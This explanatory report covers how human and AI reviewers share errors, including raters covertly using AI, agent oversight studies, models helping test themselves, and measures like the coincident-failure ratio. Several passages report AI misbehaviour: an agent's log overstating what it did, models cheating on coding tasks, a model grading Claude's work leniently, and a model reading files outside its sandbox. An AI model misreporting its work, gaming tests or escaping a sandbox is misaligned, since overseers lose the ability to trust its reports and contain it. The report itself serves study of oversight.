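Some raters consult AI without telling the developer. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from typing patterns and the text itself that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study, the estimated share was about 30%. It fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made copying and pasting harder.

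A more recent estimate is similar. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of research participants surveyed through the recruitment site Prolific said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions.

All of these figures come from writing tasks, where AI saves the most effort. Choosing the better of two answers takes a single click, so raters have less reason to use AI for it unless the answers are long or they must explain their choice. The figures therefore don't show how often professional raters consult AI. If a third did, and two raters judged each item, both would have consulted AI on about one item in nine. A developer that pays for human ratings to correct its model might then receive the model's own judgments and record them as human.

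### Learning from a supervisor with different mistakes

Goel and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from another model's answers when the two make different mistakes. They trained small models on 15 language tasks, then trained larger models on the small models' answers, including the wrong ones. This raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%.

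Part of the gain came from abilities the students already had. To separate this from what they learned from the supervisors, Goel and colleagues also trained copies of the students on the correct answers. The students were right on 42% of the questions that these copies still got wrong but the supervisors got right, so knowledge had passed from the smaller supervisors to the larger students.

Student models improved more on tasks where their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between overlap and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor. That difference therefore explained much of the apparent benefit of a dissimilar supervisor. Goel and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that similarity itself limits learning, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another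 without changing its abilities.

Encouragingly, the students in the experiment didn't simply absorb their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was wrong but the copy trained on correct answers was right, the student was right 72% of the time. A student can resist a wrong answer that conflicts with what it has already learned. But if both models have wrongly learned that the tenant has 30 days, the supervisor's answers wouldn't correct the student.

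The models were small and the tasks had fixed answers, so the size of the effect may differ for current systems. But models' errors overlap more as the models become more capable, and Goel and colleagues warn that this could leave models with less to learn from one another.

### People who check an agent's work

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, and people who rate or use one often have to judge its work from its own record of those steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

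In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering pizza, read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the browser showed two.

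The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's record. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

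For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record. A green tick marked each requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the report was wrong. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the plain record for the other four.

| Result | Plain record | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
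| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy improved with the checklist only because people accepted two correct answers that they rejected with the plain record. The checklist saved some time, but people who missed an error became more confident in the wrong answer, as in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

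With so few participants, these differences are uncertain. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use, so the agent's account would influence their judgement even more there.

### Models that help to test themselves

Developers face a similar problem when they use a model to build and run its own tests. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for evaluating Opus 4.6, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a *misaligned* model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous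 goals of this kind and it had found no evidence of them. It said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations.

The lack of evidence is less reassuring because the model had helped with the evaluations. Even without bad intentions, Opus 4.6 could distort its own tests if it misunderstood what a correct answer looked like, because it could write that mistake into the scoring software and then fail to notice it in the results. Anthropic acknowledged that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, arguing that most of the system card is "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision.

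Some important judgements still came from people. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous research abilities, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher.

Anthropic has since asked Claude to review its reports as well. For the Opus 5 system card, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the section on misaligned behaviour and access to most of the internal discussion behind it. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. It also asked the model to avoid reading discussion of earlier reviews, much as some screening centres hide the first reader's decision from the second.

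Mythos 5 identified two main shortcomings in the draft. It didn't mention that Opus 5 could pass on other agents' claims without verifying them, and it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. According to the published review, Anthropic revised the draft in response. Mythos 5 also recommended admitting that the automated tests covered few situations with several agents, and Anthropic's next system card, in September, includes such an admission. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published between the two, also has a section for Claude's review.

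These reviews were more useful than asking a model whether a report sounds right, because Mythos 5 could compare the draft with internal records and notice if Anthropic had left out something its staff already knew. It was much less likely to find a problem that the staff and their Claude-based tools had all missed, since it wouldn't be in the records.

Older Claude models also help monitor the training of newer ones. Claude Opus 4.8 searched Mythos 5.1's training transcripts and found successful cheating in about 0.06% of attempts at a large group of coding tasks, compared with between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models. Mythos 5.1 may well cheat less, but it may also cheat in ways that Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise. The login tasks are a reason to take that possibility seriously, because older models missed what a newer one could exploit in them.

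Anthropic also tests whether models favour text by Claude. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first model to do so since Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 apparently had no such bias. But the test only measures favouritism towards a named author, so a model could show no bias and still overlook the mistakes it tends to make itself.

Outside testers have caught problems that Anthropic's own evaluations did not. A testing partner found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had read files outside its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and has added measures of such escapes to its automated tests. The partner closed the loophole. It also searched its earlier results and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same test.

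## Measuring and protecting the independence of a human check

An organisation can measure how far its reviewers' mistakes coincide with those of the AI they check. Ghanem proposes the *coincident-failure ratio*, which compares a reviewer's miss rates on two sets of errors:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the first model's own errors / miss rate on errors planted independently

Suppose the law firm's reviewers miss 45% of the errors the drafting AI made and 20% of the errors a colleague planted. The ratio is 2.25. If the AI makes an error in 10% of letters, 4.5% of letters go out wrong, rather than the 2% the firm would have expected from the test with planted errors. A ratio of 1 means the reviewers catch both kinds of error equally well, and a ratio below 1 means they are better at catching this AI's errors than planted ones.

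The ratio doesn't show how well a reviewer catches errors. Someone who misses 80% of the errors in both sets has a ratio of 1, so the firm also needs to look at the miss rates themselves.

### How many errors the test needs

A small test gives a very uncertain ratio. The table shows its 95% confidence interval if the firm observes miss rates of 45% and 20%, calculated with the standard approximation for a ratio of two proportions.

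| Errors of each kind | Confidence interval for a ratio of 2.25 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 to 6.1 |
| 50 | 1.2 to 4.2 |
| 100 | 1.4 to 3.5 |
| 200 | 1.6 to 3.1 |

With 20 errors of each kind, the firm couldn't rule out a ratio of 1. With 50 it usually could, but roughly a quarter of such tests would still fail to detect a true ratio of 2.25. A hundred of each is a sensible minimum. A test of good reviewers has to be larger because they miss fewer errors. At miss rates of 11.25% and 5%, the firm would need about 500 of each for the same precision. The errors also have to be different, since ten lawyers' verdicts on the same ten errors provide less information than one verdict on each of a hundred errors.

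Planting errors takes little work, although someone must remove any that the reviewers miss before the letters reach clients. Finding the AI's own errors takes more. If there is one error in every ten letters, someone has to check about 1,000 letters against the law to find 100 errors. They can't use the same AI, because the errors it overlooked would not be counted and the ratio would look too low.

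A high ratio doesn't prove that consulting AI caused the problem. The AI's own errors may be more plausible than the planted ones, in which case a lawyer who had never used AI would also miss more of them. The firm can test this by having some reviewers work without AI on both sets. If their ratio is 1.5 and the AI users' ratio is 2.25, only the difference is evidence of harm from consultation. Ghanem predicts that the ratio will be higher when reviewers see a machine's verdict before recording their own, but presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

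Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of error, since a reviewer may be independent of the AI on dates but closely tied to it on legal reasoning. This multiplies the number of errors the test needs. The firm should also repeat the test whenever either model changes, and replace the planted errors regularly so that nobody can prepare for them.

### A test without an answer key

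If two checkers both accept a claim and its opposite, they are both wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. Gorbett and colleagues use this to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two models share errors. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and ask each model about each claim separately. The share of pairs in which both models accept both claims is the *consistency floor*, a lower bound on the true rate of false agreement.

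In one worked example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten, so false agreement is 10%. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, and these *shared flips* look exactly like agreement on the truth.

The tenant's letter would probably contain a shared flip. Suppose the firm asks two models whether the tenant has more than 21 days to appeal, and separately whether she has 21 days or fewer. If both models have learned the 30-day figure, they will both answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Neither model contradicts itself or the other, so the floor doesn't count the error.

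After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreements in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. It detects the least when the models are consistent, which is also when people are most likely to trust them. A floor above zero proves that two checkers share errors, but a floor of zero is no evidence that they don't. The proof fails if a pair of statements is badly written. For example, if the appeal period depends on which court made the order, neither statement about the 21 days is true for every order.

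### What to record about each review

Neither test helps much if the firm doesn't know which AI its reviewers used. A consultation record should include the product, the underlying model and version if the supplier discloses them, and the reviewer's question. It should also show whether she wrote down her own answer before consulting the AI and what other sources she opened. Logging this automatically will be more reliable than asking reviewers afterwards.

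*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure that produces part of such a record. The accountant must enter an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100% before she can see the AI's output. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the AI or makes people cling to a wrong first estimate. In either case, an auditor can later see how much the AI changed her judgment.

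With such records, the firm can count how often both people who signed a letter had consulted the same model. It can also compare the number of errors those pairs missed with the number that other pairs missed. Once someone discovers the 30-day error, the firm can find every other appeal letter that a reviewer approved with the same model's help.

The rate at which reviewers agree with the AI is a simpler measure, but it doesn't show whether they catch its errors. If the AI is right about 90% of letters, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 90% of the time. A reviewer who rejects one letter in ten at random also agrees with it 90% of the time, but misses 90% of the errors. Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often it is wrong. A reviewer who never overrules an AI that makes mistakes is clearly not reviewing, but one who overrules it at the expected rate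 may not be either, since he could be rejecting letters at random.

Agreement between reviewers is also a poor measure of quality. Suppose 10% of letters contain an error. Two lawyers who each miss 20% of errors independently, and never object to a correct letter, agree on 96.8% of letters. Two who always copy the same model agree on all of them, so a manager who judged quality by agreement would prefer the pair who copy.

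### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has already committed to an answer can compare it with the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of this idea. It showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. These three designs are examples of *cognitive forcing*, which prompts people to think before accepting an answer.

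When the AI was wrong, 49% of people working without it picked the right ingredient, compared with 8% of those who saw its answer immediately and 27% of those in the cognitive forcing groups. If we assume that people either adopted the AI's wrong answer or answered as they would have alone, about 84% of those who saw the answer immediately deferred to the AI, compared with 45% in the cognitive forcing groups.

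In the law firm example, with a consulted model that misses 15% of errors, that change would raise each reviewer's miss rate slightly, from 15.8% to 17.8%. But it would halve the share of letters that get past two reviewers using the same model, from 1.15% to 0.57%. The highest miss rate at which consulting a shared model still helps the pair would rise from about 5% to about 9%.

Cognitive forcing didn't improve overall accuracy in the experiment. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it, so they must have also rejected more of the AI's good advice. That is acceptable in a review chain if a missed appeal does much more harm than a needless look at the statute. The experiment is also weak evidence for deciding first in particular, because the main results combine all three designs. People rated these designs as more complex and tended to like and trust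 an interface less if they did well with it when the AI was wrong.

Later tests are less encouraging. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one condition, they decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They were no more accurate overall than when they saw its answer from the start.

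On the few pairs that the AI got wrong, people did worse when they decided before seeing its answer. Their first answers repeated the AI's mistake 26% of the time, and because they agreed with the AI, they had no prompt to look again. When their first answer was correct, seeing that the AI disagreed persuaded them to switch in 16% of cases. As a result, 38% of their final answers repeated the AI's mistake, compared with 28% when they saw its answer immediately. A procedure that shows advice only after a disagreement can therefore lead people to abandon correct answers while leaving shared errors uncorrected. The solicitor would be safer if she checked the statute after a disagreement instead of reconsidering her own opinion.

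Judging cases before seeing the AI's opinion didn't clearly help doctors either. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 American doctors on difficult cases, using a version of GPT-4 designed to discuss them. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. But the trial measured average scores with an AI that was usually right, so it doesn't show which order protects doctors better when the AI is wrong.

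Having people write something down isn't enough to make their check independent if they have already seen the AI's advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried to manipulate people who were planning a trip and a presentation. A well-timed warning cut how often they followed its advice from 72% to 54%. A warning that also required a written reply had no detectable benefit over no warning, though each group had only 30 people. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts who had made their own estimates still gave the AI's advice about half the weight in their final ones, and more when short of time.

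Judging first took about a minute longer per case in the trial by Everett and colleagues, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can tire people and make their work worse, and *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, cites work in which cognitive forcing may have increased automation bias. The evidence better supports asking for a short written answer on the most important points, such as the appeal period, than requiring a form for every paragraph.

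### Hiding answers from the second reader and from the AI

Blinding stops the partner from adopting the solicitor's opinion. It adds little work where two people already read everything, although separate readers tend to disagree more and somebody has to settle the disagreements. In the English screening records, second readers who could see that a colleague had cleared a patient showed no sign of deferring to that decision, so it is uncertain whether blinding would help patients whose cancer the first reader missed.

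Hiding the solicitor's verdict from the partner doesn't prevent errors that both lawyers pick up from the same model. The partner also has to avoid seeing the AI's verdict, at least until he has recorded his own.

A reviewer who wants an independent second opinion from an AI should also keep her own answer out of the question. In Everett's trial, doctors who judged a case first then pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, with instructions for it to do its own analysis before considering theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of the cases where it had seen them. When the AI went first, its list matched all three diagnoses from a doctor working separately on the same case only 3% of the time.

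Automated checks have a similar weakness. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) examined eight suppliers' ready-made instructions for AI judges. None of the 24 relevant sets required the judge to commit to its own answer before seeing the one under review. As the title indicates, committing first would still leave the judge's own errors in place.

### Assigning different models, or none

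A firm can also decide which model each reviewer consults. The table extends the law firm example, in which each reviewer misses 20% of errors when working alone and adopts the model's verdict half the time. It shows the share of all letters that go out wrong if the reviewers don't see each other's verdicts. Where they consult different models, the models' errors have a correlation of 0.40, the average that Begin and colleagues measured.

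| What the two reviewers consult | Models miss 5% of errors | Models miss 15% | Models miss 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.28% | 0.63% | 2.55% |
| Different models | 0.20% | 0.43% | 2.24% |
| One consults a model, the other no AI | 0.25% | 0.35% | 0.90% |
| No AI | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.40% |

Assigning the reviewers different models always helps in this example, but not by much if both models are poor at finding the drafting AI's errors. The firm should first make sure that neither reviewer consults the drafting AI. Suppose the drafting AI misses 70% of its own errors and two other models each miss 15% of them. If one reviewer consults the drafting AI and the other consults a different model, at least 0.79% of letters go out wrong, even if the two models' errors are unrelated. If both reviewers consult the same outside model, 0.63% go out wrong.

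Using a variety of models requires extra subscriptions, security checks and work to find out which model each product runs on. A firm could also lose more than it gains by assigning someone a weak model for variety.

Having one reviewer work without AI is simpler to arrange. With these numbers, it works better than sharing a model if the model misses more than 4% of the errors, and better than using two different models if they miss more than about 9%. Below those figures, the AI finds errors so well that having the second reviewer consult it too helps more than having them work independently.

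### When the unaided reviewer is less accurate

People often do worse alone than with a good model. The doctors in Everett's trial scored 75% before consulting the AI, which itself scored between 87% and 90%. Taking the AI away from every reviewer could therefore do considerable harm.

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. Suppose two lawyers consult the same model, which misses 15% of errors. Each lawyer misses 17.5% of errors overall, but the second misses 36% of the errors the first missed, because the model often missed those too. An unaided reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first lawyer's would be a better second check as long as she missed fewer than 36% of errors, about twice the aided reviewer's overall rate.

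An unaided check becomes the worse choice when people are much weaker at finding errors. If lawyers working alone missed 60% of errors, 2.25% of letters would go out wrong with one aided and one unaided lawyer, compared with about 1.7% if both consulted the same model. That could happen when reviewers work outside their own field. Finding a more competent person or a different model would then be better than insisting on an unaided check.

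A firm that can't afford an unaided second reviewer for every letter could assign one to a random 10% of letters. With a shared model that misses 15% of errors, this would reduce the share of letters that go out wrong only from 0.63% to about 0.60%. The main benefit is that the firm would learn how well its lawyers do alone and whether that is changing. Without that figure, it can't tell whether it is above or below a break-even point. Ghanem also recommends regular unaided practice so that reviewers keep their skills.

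The letters reviewed without AI have to be chosen at random. If lawyers choose them, they will probably pick easy ones and look better than they are. The firm also has to enforce the rule against using AI on these letters. When researchers asked online workers not to use AI and made copying harder, the estimated share using it fell by only about half.

If there is one error in every ten letters, a firm that sends 5,000 letters a year would have about 50 genuine errors in its random 10% sample, so a useful estimate would take about two years. Adding planted errors would produce an estimate sooner, but it would measure only how well lawyers catch planted errors.

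### Outside checks and formal proof

An outside check helps no matter which models the reviewers used, so it is the best protection where one exists. Suppose a lawyer takes five minutes per letter to look up the appeal period, and 0.63% of letters would otherwise go out with the wrong deadline. The firm would spend about 13 hours of work for each wrong letter it stopped. If both reviewers had consulted a model that missed 70% of the errors, the firm would spend a little over three hours per wrong letter. Either amount of work probably costs much less than a lost appeal and a negligence claim. Some courts already require this kind of check for citations.

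Many claims have no quick outside check, so reviewers need a way to choose which ones to investigate. Gorbett and colleagues trained a program on two models' internal activity to rank claims that both had accepted. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the claims in its most suspicious tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. The program did much worse on kinds of claims it hadn't been trained on, and few offices have access to a model's internal activity. A reviewer without that access can still focus on the claims where a shared error is most likely and would do most harm.

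Formal proof is the strongest outside check. A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in a precise language, and a *proof assistant*, an ordinary program with fixed logical rules, tests whether each step follows from the ones before. The check works even if one model wrote every step, because the program rejects a false step however convincing it sounds.

Such a check can find mistakes that human reviewers have accepted. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The theorem lists the basic components of all finite groups, which are mathematical structures that describe symmetry. Its human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, completed the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them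 minor.

The proof-checking program can only confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to confirm that the statement matches what they meant. Suppose an engineer wants proof that a program sorts a list, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof of this would be valid. The engineer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Similarly, if someone had left a condition out of the formal definition of a simple group, the agents might have proved a different theorem from the one mathematicians wanted.

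Ghanem gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a formal proof that it meets its specification. The proof assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and the program that translates the code for the machine work correctly. People still need to check those parts, although the assumptions don't make the proof less reliable.

Checking a formal statement and its definitions usually takes far less reading than checking the proof. Reviewers would do well to check the statement without AI, because a model that misunderstood the request may write the wrong statement and then confirm that it matches the request. Two people could each write the statement separately and use the proof assistant to check a proof that the two versions are equivalent. That would expose a slip by either person, though not a misunderstanding they shared.

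Most professional judgements can't be formalised in this way. No proof assistant can establish whether the tenant should appeal or negotiate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, mentions automation bias by name. Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, particularly when it gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

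Awareness is a modest requirement, given the evidence that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. The text doesn't require overseers to make their own judgment before they see the output, or to be tested on how many errors they catch.

The EU AI Act requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately confirm a remote biometric identification. Police, migration, border control and asylum work is exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system.

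Neither provision applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, on 24 July 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, this law postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The European Commission's timeline says the rules will apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

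The amended text of Article 14 on the European Commission's site doesn't mention AI that overseers consult themselves. Its provision on automation bias concerns the high-risk system's output, so it doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that someone uses to check that output. It requires two people to verify a match separately, but doesn't address whether they may use the same AI.

Both people also know what the system concluded, because their task is to confirm a match. An organisation could hide the system's conclusion by mixing in pairs of photographs that it knows show different people. Each person would judge every pair without AI before learning which ones the system had matched. The share of added pairs that they wrongly confirmed as matches would also give the organisation their miss rate on planted errors.
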